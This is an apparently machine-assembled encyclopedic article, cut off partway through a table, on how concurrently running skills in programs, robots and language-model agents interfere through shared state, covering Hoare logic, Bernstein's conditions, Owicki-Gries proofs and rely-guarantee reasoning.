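# Interference between concurrently executing skills through shared state and resources

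## What a skill's guarantee says and how a second skill can break it

Skills interfere when two of them, each reliable alone, use the same objects, money or machinery at the same time and one spoils something the other needs. A skill here is a reusable course of action with a condition for starting, a way of acting and a condition for stopping. Examples are a payment script, a robot's trained routine for docking with its charger, and a language-model agent (a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a file editor) carrying out a repeatable job. Computer scientists have studied interference between programs for decades. Interference now also occurs in robotics and among agents, because people test skills one by one, collect them in libraries and then run several together.

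### Skills as options

The usual formal definition of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from trial and reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an *option* as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. At each step, the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the option either stops there or continues. One of their examples is the docking routine, whose policy covers only the states in which the charger is in sight. Those states form I, and β equals 1 once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. When options run in sequence and option *a* ends in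 a state outside the initiation set of option *b*, the system skips *b*.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of skills for language-model agents, adopts this definition almost unchanged. In it, a skill has an applicability condition (the counterpart of I), a policy, a termination condition (the counterpart of β) and a callable interface with a name, parameters and return values. Skills come in three forms, since the policy may be program code, a learned controller or written instructions that a model follows.

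*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), another survey, uses the word "skill" more loosely, for functions, natural-language instructions, workflow graphs and learned adapters, and also for the folders that agent developers publish and download, each built around an instruction file named SKILL.md. Such a folder can cause interference only when an agent follows its instructions, and the skill is then the whole course of action that results.

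### Guarantees obtained alone

A guarantee about a skill is either a proof or a measurement. The standard form for a proof goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced what people now call the Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

In the triple {P} C {Q}, P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. The triple means that if P holds when C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds when C finishes. Hoare's rule of composition extends this to longer programs. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} hold, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} also holds.

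The rule assumes that whatever C₁ left true is still true when C₂ starts. This holds for a program that runs alone, because nothing else can change the state between the two commands. Hoare listed "parallel execution" among the areas that his axioms did not cover.

A triple also omits any change its author did not think to write down. In *SkillSpec*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used language models to derive preconditions and postconditions for 515 published agent skills, once from the declared purpose and once from the instructions and code, and then looked for disagreements between the two. They confirmed 763 defects in 239 of the skills. One skill joins a list of audio segments into an audiobook and then deletes every segment. Someone who only wants the audiobook may never notice, but a second skill transcribing the same segments would lose its input partway through, even though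 the audiobook skill had done what its user asked.

Measured success rates depend on the same assumption. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, ran 87 tasks on 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Ready-made skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For every trial the benchmark built a fresh container, a sealed-off copy of the working environment, which is the right design for finding out how much a skill adds. But the 50.5% is then an estimate of

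Pr(the task passes | a fresh start, and nobody else touches the container).

If a second agent edits files in the same container, the rate might stay the same or fall to nearly zero, and the benchmark does not show which.

For learned policies, the option model assumes that no other skill is acting. It gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the action taken. If another skill acts in the same interval, the next state also depends on that skill's action, and the probabilities are wrong. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan (2001) state this assumption in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions*, where they define an option's one-step transition probability "assuming that no other option is initiated". They can multiply these probabilities to model several options running at once because they let options run together only if each controls different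 state variables. In their factory example, loading a part and delivering a part both control the robot's position, so the model forbids running them together.

### Interleaving and atomic steps

Two skills run concurrently when one starts before the other has ended. They need not act at the same instant, since a single processor, or a single agent with two errands, can switch between them. An atomic step is one that no other skill can interrupt or observe half done. An interleaving is one possible order in which the atomic steps of all the skills take effect, with each skill's own steps staying in sequence. Two skills with two atomic steps each have six interleavings, and two skills with ten each have 184,756.

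Numbers like that are why testing finds so few of these errors. Owicki and Gries (1976) extended Hoare's logic to parallel programs in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*. They argued that such programs need proofs even more than sequential ones do, because the particular execution order that exposes a mistake may never occur during a test.

The result of running two processes together can depend on which operations are atomic. Owicki and Gries describe a variable x that starts at 0, with one process adding 1 and another adding 2. If each addition is atomic, x ends at 3 in either order. If each addition is instead a read followed by a separate write, both processes can read 0, and x then ends at 1 or 2, depending on which writes last.

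The usual remedy is to make skills wait for one another, but this can lead to deadlock, livelock or starvation. In a deadlock, each skill waits for something that another holds, so none can take its next step. In a livelock, the skills keep acting in response to one another, like two people who sidestep the same way in a corridor, and none gets closer to finishing. In starvation, one skill waits forever while others keep taking the resource ahead of it. A Hoare triple rules out none of these failures because it concerns only runs that finish, so a skill that waits forever on every run satisfies any triple.

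### The shared budget

Let a budget b hold 100. Skill A buys one item for 60 and skill B buys a different item for 60. Each skill has two atomic steps.

1. Check: read b, and stop if b is below 60.
2. Spend: set b to b − 60 and take the item.

Two triples describe A when it runs alone, and B has the same two with the names exchanged.

- Limit: {b ≥ 0} A {b ≥ 0}
- Purchase: {b ≥ 60} A {b ≥ 0 and A has its item}

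By Hoare's rule for assignments, b ≥ 0 holds after the spend if b − 60 ≥ 0, that is b ≥ 60, held just before it. The check allows the spend only when b ≥ 60. If the check fails, the skill stops and b keeps its value. So neither skill can overdraw a budget that starts non-negative.

Now let the steps interleave.

| Step | Budget afterwards | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 100 | 100 ≥ 60, so A goes on |
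| B checks | 100 | 100 ≥ 60, so B goes on |
| A spends | 40 | A ends correctly, but b ≥ 60 is now false |
| B spends | −20 | B breaks the limit |

B's proof needs b ≥ 60 to hold from B's check until B's spend, but A's spend at the third step makes it false in between. This is interference, which means that a step of one skill makes false something that another skill's success depends on. Neither skill has a bug that a test of that skill alone could find.

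Four of the six interleavings end at −20, the ones in which both checks come before either spend. How often this happens in real runs depends on how long the gap between check and spend lasts. In an ordinary program the gap may last microseconds. A language-model agent often calls the model during the gap, which gives the other agents plenty of time to make their own checks.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, created this situation with live models. Three sub-agents, helpers that run at the same time for one parent task, shared a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a hundred-thousandth of a dollar. Each checked the cap, called the model and then recorded the cost. Each call cost 23 units, so the total was 69, which exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. Khan set the model to give nearly identical output each time, so the trials demonstrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how common the failure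 is elsewhere. Khan also varied the cap, and the unguarded code overspent exactly when three calls cost more than the cap, so a developer who tested it only with a cap of 100 would have seen no failures.

Databases can fail in a way similar to the example. In *Seeing is Believing* (2016), a paper on database consistency, Alice and Bob share a checking account and a savings account with $30 in each, and either may withdraw money as long as the combined balance covers it. Both see a total of $60, then Alice withdraws $40 from checking and Bob withdraws $40 from savings, leaving a total of −$20. The withdrawals change different accounts, so a check for conflicting writes would not detect the problem. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* analyses the same pattern and notes that the two transactions "both act properly in isolation".

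The skills can also overspend the budget without the record showing it. If each skill reads the balance and then writes back what is left, both can read 100, spend 60, and write 40. The record then shows 40 left although the purchases total 120, and nobody learns of the overdraft until the bill arrives.

Running the skills one after the other prevents all of this. A checks the budget, finds 100 and spends 60. B then checks, finds 40 and stops. The budget ends at 40 and the limit holds, but B has no item. No triple has failed, because B's purchase triple applies only when b ≥ 60 at the start, and B started at 40. In options terms, A ended in a state outside B's initiation set, so B never ran.

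The example contains two failures with different causes. The order of the steps causes the overdraft, which breaks the budget limit. The missing purchase is an unmet precondition, because the two items cost 120 together and the budget holds 100. No schedule lets both skills buy their items within the budget, even if each can do so when tested with a full budget. The tools of concurrency theory address the overdraft. A designer can write down which changes by others a skill tolerates (a rely condition), give each skill ownership of its own part of the money, or allow only runs whose result matches that of running the skills one at a time in some order (serializable runs). None of these tools removes the shortage, although ownership reveals it before anyone spends.

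Reserving budget based on high estimates can make a shortage worse than necessary. When Khan put a lock around the check and had each sub-agent reserve its estimated cost beforehand, the overspending stopped, but only one sub-agent in three ran. The estimate was 31 per call, so two reservations exceeded the cap of 60, although two calls at the actual cost of 23 would have fitted.

Money is the easiest shared thing to do sums with, but skills meet over many others:

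- Objects, such as files, database records and parts on a workbench. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, addresses the case in which two agents read the same piece of shared text, both write valid changes, and one silently overwrites the other.
- Money.
- Tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter and bill language models.
- Time, when several skills have to finish before one deadline or queue for one machine.
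- Battery charge, which every skill on a robot drains, including those that only look around.
- Actuators, meaning the motors, wheels and grippers that can obey only one command at a time.
- Space, since two arms cannot be in the same place.

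## When reads and writes alone rule out interference

The simplest way to rule out interference between two skills is to compare what they may read and write, without considering their purpose. Let R be the set of things a skill may read and W the set it may write, which together form its footprint. R must include anything the skill's start condition, end condition or policy may read. For example, the docking routine stops when it loses sight of the charger, so whether the charger is in view belongs to R even if the steering never uses it.

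### Bernstein's conditions

Bernstein (1966), in *Analysis of Programs for Parallel Processing*, asked when two successive portions of a program can run in parallel and still produce the same results. For skills A and B, the answer is three conditions:

- W(A) ∩ R(B) = ∅, so A writes nothing that B reads.
- W(B) ∩ R(A) = ∅, so B writes nothing that A reads.
- W(A) ∩ W(B) = ∅, so no variable has two writers.

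R(A) and R(B) may overlap because reading something doesn't change it, as the University of Utah's *Notes on Data Dependences and Reordering Transformations* (2011) point out.

These conditions suffice because B writes nothing that A reads. In any interleaving, each of A's reads returns either an initial value or something A wrote itself. A's first read therefore returns what it would if A ran alone, so A takes the same next step, and so on for every later read. The same holds for B. Each changed variable ends with the value its only writer gave it, so every interleaving finishes in the same state. If the skills make random choices, each keeps the probabilities it has alone, provided the two choose independently.

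Checking only for two writers is not enough, because a skill that writes nothing can still go wrong. An example in *CIS 4307*, a set of Temple University course notes, starts with $1,000 in one account and $2,000 in another. One process moves $100 from the first account to the second while another prints both balances. If the printing falls between the withdrawal and the deposit, the report shows $900 and $2,000, so $100 appears to be missing even though the two processes never write to the same variable.

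The conditions protect what a skill does. A proof about the skill may also mention things the skill never touches. Take the triple

{y = 0} x := 1 {x = 1 and y = 0}

and run the program alongside another that sets y to 1. All three conditions hold, but the postcondition is false at the end. An agent skill that promises to write a report and leave the rest of the folder as it was has a promise of this kind, since it may never open the other files. For the stand-alone guarantee to survive, R must include every variable in the precondition and the postcondition as well.

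Bernstein's conditions are sufficient to rule out interference, but not necessary. Two skills that both turn on the same light violate the third condition without interfering with each other. The Temple notes call the conditions "informative but too demanding" because people usually want to run activities that share data.

### Options that read what others control

Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan keep only the condition on writes. They divide the state variables that an option *o* uses into Ω, the variables that change only through *o*, and φ, the variables that *o* reads but other processes change. Two options are *coherent* if their Ω sets share no variables. Coherent options may run in parallel, even if one reads what the other controls.

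Their factory example has two variables, the robot's position and a flag, part-ready, which shows whether a part is waiting at the loading station.

| Option | Controls (Ω) | Only reads (φ) |
|---|---|---|
| load-part | position | part-ready |
| deliver-part | position | part-ready |
| inventory | part-ready | nothing |

Inventory is coherent with either of the other two, which are not coherent with each other.

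A set of coherent options that start together makes up a *multi-option*. Its one-step transition probability is a product:

ξ(s, s′) = ∏ᵢ ξᵢ(sᵢ, sᵢ′)

Here ξᵢ is the probability that option *i* gives its own variables their new values in one step, given the current values of the variables it uses. If load-part moves the robot one cell forward with probability 0.9 and inventory clears the flag with probability 0.05, both happen in the same step with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

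Longer runs chain these steps together, and the model needs a rule for when a multi-option ends. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan consider two. Under T1 it ends as soon as any option ends, and the others stop where they are. Under T2 it ends when every option has ended. For T1, the probability of ending in state s′ after exactly k steps is

ξ(s, s′, k) · (1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − βᵢ(s′)))

The left factor is the probability of reaching s′ at step k before any option has ended, and the right factor is the probability that at least one option ends there.

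Their theorem is that a process that chooses only among multi-options, and runs each one until it ends, forms a semi-Markov decision process. In such a process, an action may last any number of steps, but the chances of each outcome and duration depend only on the state in which the action began. They sketch a proof by identifying the required components: states, actions (the multi-options), an expected reward for each action in each state, and a joint distribution over the next state and the time of the next decision. Standard planning and learning algorithms therefore apply, with each multi-option treated as one indivisible action.

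The options must be Markov, meaning their behaviour depends only on the current state. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan give the example of an option that violates this by walking twice around a room before leaving. To predict when it will end, a planner would have to know how long it has been running, which the state does not include.

The theorem concerns planning and doesn't guarantee that each option still succeeds. Suppose load-part starts ten steps from the station with part-ready true. If it runs alone, the flag stays true and the robot finds its part. Now suppose inventory runs alongside it, with a 0.05 chance at each step of clearing the flag for good. The product formula is correct at every step, and chaining it gives a probability of 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, that a part is still there when the robot arrives. A planner that uses the joint model will get 0.60, but someone who relies on load-part's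 stand-alone record will expect success every time. The options are coherent, yet the pair fails Bernstein's conditions because inventory writes the flag that load-part reads.

Bernstein's conditions can also forbid useful overlap, though. In Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan's own experiment, an agent walks between rooms with locked doors. A *hallway* option takes it to a door and reads whether it holds the key, and a *pickup-key* option controls the state of the key. If the agent runs the options one at a time, it walks to the door and then waits six steps for the key. If it runs them in parallel, which Bernstein's conditions forbid, it gets the key ready on the way and reaches the goal in fewer steps. The overlap is risky because the agent may drop a key it is holding, with probability 0.3 at each step, and recovering the key takes ten steps. The agent therefore has to start the pickup at the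 right moment, and it learned roughly when over repeated trials in which it could run the options together. Skills that developers test one at a time have not been through such trials.

### Independent bindings and fair interleaving

In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill impose a stricter condition than Bernstein's and get a stronger conclusion, that both skills reach their goals. Their program, Toast, simulates a short-order cook who makes omelettes, pancakes and toast at the same time. Each recipe refers to a schematic kitchen with one egg, one pan and one whisk. A *binding* matches these to real objects, so that "the egg" becomes egg 10 and "the pan" becomes pan 4. Two bindings are *independent* if they have no objects in common, which rules out even reading the same object.

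In Agre and Horswill's formalism, an interleaving is a rule that chooses, based on the state, which of two policies acts next. It is *fair* if, from any state, both policies act at least once within a finite number of steps. Suppose each policy reaches its goal and then halts, meaning it stays there. Agre and Horswill prove that if the bindings are independent and the interleaving is fair, the interleaved policy reaches both goals and halts.

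The proof follows the objects of one policy, p₁. Alone, p₁ takes them through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the last of which is its goal. In the interleaved run, each step of p₁ moves them to the next of these states, and each step of the other policy, p₂, leaves them unchanged because p₂ cannot touch them. The objects therefore pass through the same states with pauses, and since the interleaving is fair, p₁ gets its n steps in finite time. The same argument covers p₂.

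Independence ensures that neither policy undoes the other's work, but without fairness the work might never happen. Agre and Horswill's example of a bad interleaving always chooses the toast, which leaves the egg unharmed but uncooked. Bernstein's conditions don't ensure that the work happens either, since they compare the results of runs in which both skills finish.

The binding also has to stay fixed. A cook who picks an arbitrary uncooked egg at each moment might start infinitely many eggs without finishing one.

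The requirement that a policy halts is harder to meet than it looks. Agre and Horswill describe two switches and a single action that flips both at once. Either switch is easy to turn on by itself, but if one starts on and the other off, no sequence of flips gets both on, because the agent cannot leave the finished switch alone while working on the other. They fix this by adding an action that does nothing, and they remark that its availability "is not a trivial assumption". On a real stove, for example, an egg left on the heat goes from cooked to burnt while the cook butters the toast, even though neither policy touches it. Fairness does not prevent this, because it puts no limit on how long the egg may wait.

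Independent bindings also need separate tools, so the result does not cover making two omelettes with one whisk. Agre and Horswill observe that people mostly avoid this problem by owning enough of the things that stay occupied, such as bowls and stove burners. Duplicating equipment is reasonable for whisks, but it does not work for a shared budget or a live database, where a condition for ruling out interference has to permit two skills to act on the same object.

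### Steps that commute

Two steps commute if they give the same result in either order. Steps with disjoint footprints in Bernstein's sense always commute, but steps on the same object can too, such as two atomic additions to one counter.

If every step of A commutes with every step of B, all interleavings of the two end in the same state. Swapping neighbouring steps of A and B can turn any interleaving into one where all of A's steps come first, and no swap changes the result. With ten steps each, this takes at most 100 swaps, and a designer can establish that all 184,756 interleavings end in the same state by checking 100 pairs of steps.

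A proof often needs less than full commutation. *Reduction* (Lipton, 1975) uses steps that can move in only one direction. A step f is a *right mover* if, whenever a step h of another process runs immediately after f, the order h, f would also have been possible and would have given the same values. A *left mover* can likewise swap with a step of another process that ran immediately before it.

Acquiring a resource is typically a right mover and releasing one a left mover. If A takes a lock and B then acts, B evidently did not need that lock, so B could have acted first. If B acts while A still holds the lock, B could also have acted after A released it. Lipton proves this for semaphores, which are counters with two atomic operations. P(a) waits until a is above 0 and subtracts 1, and V(a) adds 1. Every P is a right mover and every V is a left mover.

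This lets a prover treat several steps as a single step that nothing can interrupt. Suppose a block of steps in one process consists of right movers, then a single step of any kind, then left movers, which *The Reduction Theorem* (2016) writes as R; X; L. If steps of other processes fall inside the block, the movers can swap places with them until the block's steps are consecutive.

Lipton adds the requirement that every step of the block after the first can always run. Without it, the analysis can miss deadlocks. For example, if one process repeatedly takes lock *a* and then lock *b* while another takes *b* and then *a*, both are stuck once each holds its first lock. Treating either block as atomic removes this deadlock from the analysis, although the real program still has it. Lipton proves that if the requirement holds, the simplified program deadlocks exactly when the original does, and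 both have the same final states.

One of Lipton's examples shows how much work this saves. Counter *a* starts at 0 and counter *b* at N, where N is positive. One process repeats P(a); V(b), and the other repeats P(b); V(a). A direct proof that they never deadlock has to go through cases, because a + b may be N, N − 1 or N − 2, depending on how many processes are between their P and V. But V is a left mover and can always run, so each pair can be treated as one step that moves a unit from one counter to the other. Then a + b is always N, so at least one counter is positive and at least one process can run.

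We can also use commutation to locate the fault in the two purchasing skills. B's check does not commute with A's spend, because it passes if it comes before the spend and fails if it comes after. This pair would cause the overdraft even if every other step were harmless.

Commutation alone does not protect the limit. If each skill were a single atomic step that subtracted 60 without checking the budget, the steps would commute, but a budget of 100 would end at −20 in either order. When steps commute, running the skills concurrently gives the same result as running one after the other, so if the sequential run breaks the limit, the concurrent run does too.

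Whether two operations commute also depends on whether one compares their effects on memory or on abstract values. Weide, Sivilotti and Sitaraman study programs that use abstract data types, which programmers know by their operations rather than their memory layout. They let programmers annotate these types with non-interference specifications. They also prove that non-interfering statements commute, and use this to justify a proof rule for programs that split into parallel branches and then wait for all of them. Reasoning at this level is useful because, for example, adding two different names to a set gives the same set in either order, even if both additions rearrange the same memory cells. The implementation still has to keep the two additions from corrupting each other while they run.

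The same judgment applies to agents. If two agents each file a ticket in a bug tracker, the filings commute as long as nobody cares which ticket gets the lower number. The filings no longer commute if one agent then edits "the latest ticket".

### Noninterference in computer security

In security research, "noninterference" instead means that certain users of a system must not affect what certain other users see. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced the term in *Security Policies and Security Models*, which models a system as a state machine. Users issue commands that may change its state, and a function gives the output each user sees in each state.

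Let w be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it. For a group of users G, let P_G(w) be the same sequence with all of G's commands deleted, and write wᵤ for what user u sees after w. Then G is noninterfering with another group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ

G interferes with G′ if anyone in G′ could ever tell a run of the system with G's commands from the same run without them. Goguen and Meseguer apply the same test to sets of commands. Suppose the commands that create, write, modify and delete a file do not interfere with user u. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to u that it does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it since.

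Nobody can check every sequence one by one. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives conditions on single steps that are enough. Group the states into classes that look alike to u. Three things must hold for every u:

- When u acts in two states that look alike to u, the outputs are the same.
- One action applied to two states that look alike leads to two states that look alike.
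- An action by anyone who must not interfere with u leads to a state that looks, to u, like the one before.

By induction on the length of the sequence, deleting the forbidden actions then never changes what u sees.

For most skills the deletion test is stricter than necessary, because it counts any visible difference, harmful or not. If another skill tops up the shared budget from 100 to 150 before A checks it, A sees a different number, so the top-up interferes with A in Goguen and Meseguer's sense, even though A's purchase goes through either way. The pickup-key option also interferes with the hallway option in this sense, although it helps. The deletion test is right when one party must learn nothing about another, as when agents working for two competing clients share a server, but it is too strict for someone who only wants A's purchase to succeed.

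The noninterference test is too weak in one respect. It covers only what a party can observe, so it protects a stand-alone guarantee only if the skill could observe everything the guarantee mentions. For example, a delivery robot's postcondition may be that the parcel is on the doorstep, though the robot has no sensor that could detect the parcel once the robot has left. Another robot can then carry the parcel off without changing any output the first one will ever get.

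Noninterference applies in one direction, and a policy can allow some influence. Rushby mainly studies policies that allow influence only through an approved intermediary. In one example, a controller receives unencrypted messages on one side and sends them to a network on the other. The unencrypted side may affect the network side only through the encryption unit or a bypass for message headers. Whether an action breaks the policy then depends on what follows it, because the influence is allowed only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. A designer could similarly require that two purchasing skills affect each other only through a service that manages the budget.

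### Footprints that cover nearly everything

All of these tests compare footprints, or something close to them, and many current skills have very large footprints. A robot policy that takes a whole camera image as input reads everything in view. Under Bernstein's conditions, no other skill can move anything in view while the policy runs, including the robot's other arm. The policy may ignore most of the image, but its list of inputs does not show which parts it ignores.

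Language-model agents read just as widely. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that search entire repositories, list every resource in a section of a cluster and fetch the surrounding context. They add that most overlaps with such a broad read set are harmless. For example, if one agent appends a line to a log file that another has scanned, the second agent's plan doesn't depend on that line. The conditions would still keep the two agents from running together if applied strictly.

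Developers therefore often ignore reads and only keep the agents' writes separate, as Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan do with coherent options. This fails in the same way as load-part and inventory. Lyu and colleagues measured a case on a live cluster in which two agents with separate write sets still left a faulty copy of a setting, because one agent copied it before the other repaired it. *S-Bus* illustrates the problem with four agents that fix a bug in Django, a web framework. Each agent writes its own document, and all of them read a shared description of the database. One agent switches that description from PostgreSQL to SQLite for testing. Two others have already read the old version, and they finish a migration script and tests for the wrong database without any error appearing.

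An agent's read set is hard to record because the agent can use something it fetched much earlier and still has in its conversation history. The *S-Bus* middleware logs every document an agent requests. In its main experiment, the log for a single step contained only 26.1% of the references in that step. The log of everything fetched since the session began covered 99.8% of the documents that agents reported using. But agents also reported documents they hadn't used, over-reporting by 32% according to a language-model judge and 49% according to a human annotator.

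When a skill's reads and writes are not known in advance, the safe policy is to assume that it conflicts with every other skill. *n-VM* (2026), a blockchain design, runs transactions in parallel when their read and write sets do not conflict. For a simple transfer, the scheduler finds both accounts in the transaction itself. It cannot determine beforehand what a contract call will access, so it marks both of the call's sets as "global", which conflicts with every other transaction. Under that rule, an agent that chooses which files to open as it works would always run alone.

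## Rely-guarantee reasoning: stating what each skill tolerates and promises

Footprints show which objects two skills share, but not what each skill does to them. Two skills can safely write to the same balance if neither makes a change that breaks the other. To check this, a designer has to know which conditions must hold at each point in each skill, and a proof about the skill lists them.

### Checking every step against every proof

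Owicki and Gries start from a *proof outline*, which is the program with an assertion written before each step and after the last one. When the skill runs alone, each assertion is true by the time the skill reaches it. In the budget example, each skill checks that the balance b is at least 60 and then spends 60. The outline for A's limit triple is

{b ≥ 0} check {b ≥ 60} spend {b ≥ 0}

The next task is to compare this outline with the other skill's steps. Let T be a step of B, and let pre(T) be the assertion in front of T in B's own outline. For every assertion p in A's outline, the following triple must hold:

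{p and pre(T)} T {p}

In other words, if T runs while p is true, p must still be true afterwards. When all such triples hold in both directions, Owicki and Gries call the outlines *interference-free*. Their rule for parallel programs then lets us conclude that if both preconditions hold at the start and both skills finish, both postconditions hold at the end.

B's check changes nothing, so only its spend can do harm.

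| Assertion in A's outline | Triple to check for B's spend | Result |
|---|---|---|
| b ≥ 0, at the start | {b ≥ 0 and b ≥ 60} b := b − 60 {b ≥ 0} | holds |
| b ≥ 60, before A's spend | {b ≥ 60 and b ≥ 60} b := b − 60 {b ≥ 60} | fails, for example from 100 to 40 |
| b ≥ 0, at the end | {b ≥ 0 and b ≥ 60} b := b − 60 {b ≥ 0} | holds |

The failed triple is the cause of the overdraft, and finding it did not require trying any interleavings. Owicki and Gries consider this the method's main strength, because people easily miss a case when they imagine two programs running at once, whereas comparing a list of steps with a list of assertions is mechanical.

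A failed triple means either that the program is wrong or that its proof claims more than it needs to. Take the earlier pair of atomic additions, of 1 and 2, to a variable x that starts at 0. The obvious outline for the first process is {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1}, and the other process can falsify both assertions. Owicki and Gries weaken them:

- {x = 0 or x = 2} x := x + 1 {x = 1 or x = 3}
- {x = 0 or x = 1} x := x + 2 {x = 2 or x = 3}

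These outlines are interference-free, and the only value that satisfies both postconditions is 3. The same trick doesn't help the purchasing skills, because A's spend needs the full condition b ≥ 60 and the program itself is wrong.

The number of checks grows with the size of the library. Suppose each skill has ten steps that change shared state, and therefore eleven assertions. Two skills need 2 × 10 × 11 = 220 checks, far fewer than their 184,756 interleavings. If any two of N skills may run together, the total is 110 × N(N − 1), or 269,500 for a library of 50. A 51st skill adds 11,000. A tool can dismiss most of these checks immediately because the step and the assertion mention different variables.

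The harder requirement is that whoever checks the skills must have the code and proof for every one. The author of the 51st skill has to compare it with 50 programs by other people, and repeat the comparison whenever a step in any of them changes. If a skill consists of instructions to a language model, there may be no fixed steps to compare, since the model chooses them as it goes.

Lamport makes a related criticism in his comments on his own paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. In Hoare's logic, one can prove a triple for a piece of a program and then ignore what is inside it. The Owicki-Gries method loses this advantage because its interference check depends on what is inside every piece. Lamport regards the method as "a particular way of structuring the proof of a global invariant", meaning a single condition on the whole program that every step preserves.

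### Rely and guarantee conditions

In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, Jones (1983) objected that checking finished programs comes too late, because a failed check may expose a mistaken assumption on which much other work already depends. Jones proposed instead writing the permitted interference into each program's specification before writing the program.

This takes two new conditions, each a relation between two states. Let b be a value before a change and b′ the value after it. A *rely condition* describes the changes by others that a skill tolerates. It may be strict, such as x′ = x (nobody else changes x), or looser, such as t′ ≤ t (others may lower t but never raise it). A *guarantee condition* describes the changes the skill limits itself to.

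Hayes (2016) writes the resulting five-part specification as

{P, R} c {G, Q}

where P is the precondition, R the rely condition, c the program, G the guarantee condition and Q the postcondition. (R no longer stands for a read set.) The specification means that if c starts in a state where P holds, and every change by others satisfies R, then every change by c satisfies G, and Q holds if c finishes. If somebody else's change violates R, the specification promises nothing about c from then on.

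Jones compares the rely condition to a precondition, because a developer may assume both, and the guarantee condition to a postcondition, because a developer must deliver both. By the same reasoning, a skill's replacement may tolerate more interference than the specification requires or change less shared state than it allows, but it may not tolerate less or change more.

Jones requires the rely and guarantee relations to be reflexive and transitive. A rely condition must be reflexive because the other skills may do nothing. It must be transitive because they may take several steps between two of the skill's own, and the skill can detect only their combined effect.

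What if a specification contains neither condition? Jones's convention is that the program relies on nothing else changing and promises nothing about its own changes. This is the stand-alone guarantee written out in full:

{P, nothing changes} c {any change, Q}

Two skills that write shared state are incompatible if each relies on "nothing changes" and guarantees only "any change", because "any change" doesn't imply "nothing changes". A skill that comes with only a success rate measured in a fresh container has this rely and guarantee. Its documentation may describe its results well without telling the author of a second skill which changes it tolerates or which it might make.

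*Stability* connects the rely condition to the proof. An assertion p is stable under R if p remains true after any change that R allows:

if p holds in state s, and R relates s to s′, then p holds in s′.

To prove a five-part specification, the skill's author first writes an ordinary proof outline, as if the skill ran alone. The author then checks that every assertion before or after an atomic step is stable under R, and that every atomic step satisfies G. These checks don't require the code of any other skill. The ten-step skill needs eleven stability checks and ten checks against G, each done once.

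Stability also helps an author decide how cautiously to write assertions. After a skill reads a balance of 100, "b = 100" is true, but a top-up to 150 makes it false. The skill only needs "b ≥ 60", which remains true after the top-up. Under the rely condition b′ ≥ b, which permits top-ups, "b ≥ 60" is stable and "b = 100" is not.

### The parallel rule

Suppose a designer wants to carry out a job by running two skills in parallel. The job has a specification of its own, and Jones lists what the designer must prove:

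1. The job's precondition implies the precondition of each skill.
2. The job's rely condition implies the rely condition of each skill, so that neither skill counts on more calm than the surroundings offer.
3. Each skill's guarantee condition implies the other skill's rely condition.
4. Each skill's guarantee condition implies the job's guarantee condition.
5. Some relation between the starting state and all later states, called a *dynamic invariant*, holds at the start, and every change that the skills or the surroundings may make preserves it.
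6. The dynamic invariant and the two postconditions together imply the job's postcondition.

The third item replaces the whole Owicki-Gries comparison. It compares two written conditions, so the designer can check it before either program exists.

Höfner (2023), in *Rely-Guarantee*, a set of lecture slides, gives a more compact version. From

{P₁, R ∨ G₂} c₁ {G₁, Q₁} and {P₂, R ∨ G₁} c₂ {G₂, Q₂}

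one may conclude

{P₁ ∧ P₂, R} c₁ ∥ c₂ {G₁ ∨ G₂, Q₁ ∧ Q₂}

Here ∥ means "in parallel with". The first skill must tolerate R ∨ G₂, because a change it didn't make comes either from outside the pair or from the second skill. The conclusion has the same five parts as each premise, so a designer can treat the pair as a single skill and combine it with a third. The Owicki-Gries method lacks this hierarchical structure, as Lamport pointed out.

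Höfner's version leaves out the dynamic invariant, so it can prove less. Jones (2016), in *Reasoning about Interference (or lack thereof)*, restores the lost strength by adding (R ∨ G₁ ∨ G₂)* to the postcondition, where the star means any number of steps in a row, each satisfying R, G₁ or G₂. This is the strongest statement about the whole run that the rely and guarantee conditions support.

The rule isn't circular, even though A and B depend on each other, because steps happen one after another. A keeps its guarantee condition only if B's steps satisfy A's rely condition. B ensures that by keeping its own guarantee condition, which it does only if A's steps satisfy B's rely condition. Suppose that some run contains steps that violate a guarantee condition, and that A took the earliest of them. All of B's steps up to then kept B's guarantee condition, so they satisfied A's rely condition.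 But A's specification says that A keeps its guarantee condition for as long as the others have satisfied its rely condition, so A can't have taken that step. The same argument applies to B. Since no run can have an earliest violation, no run has any violations.

That is an induction over the steps of a run. Coleman and Jones instead prove a set of rely-guarantee rules sound by induction over the structure of the program. Their proof covers nested parallelism and termination.

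The earliest-violation argument works for promises about the next step but not for promises to do something eventually. If A promises to finish once B has finished, and B promises to finish once A has finished, both keep their promises in a run where neither ever does anything. Jones noted in 1983 that the method did not yet handle deadlock.

Jones's main example is a search for the smallest index in an array whose entry passes some test. Several tasks each search their own group of indices and share a variable t, which starts one past the end of the array and holds the lowest passing index found so far.

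| Part of the specification | For each task |
|---|---|
| Rely condition | its entries in the array don't change, and t never rises |
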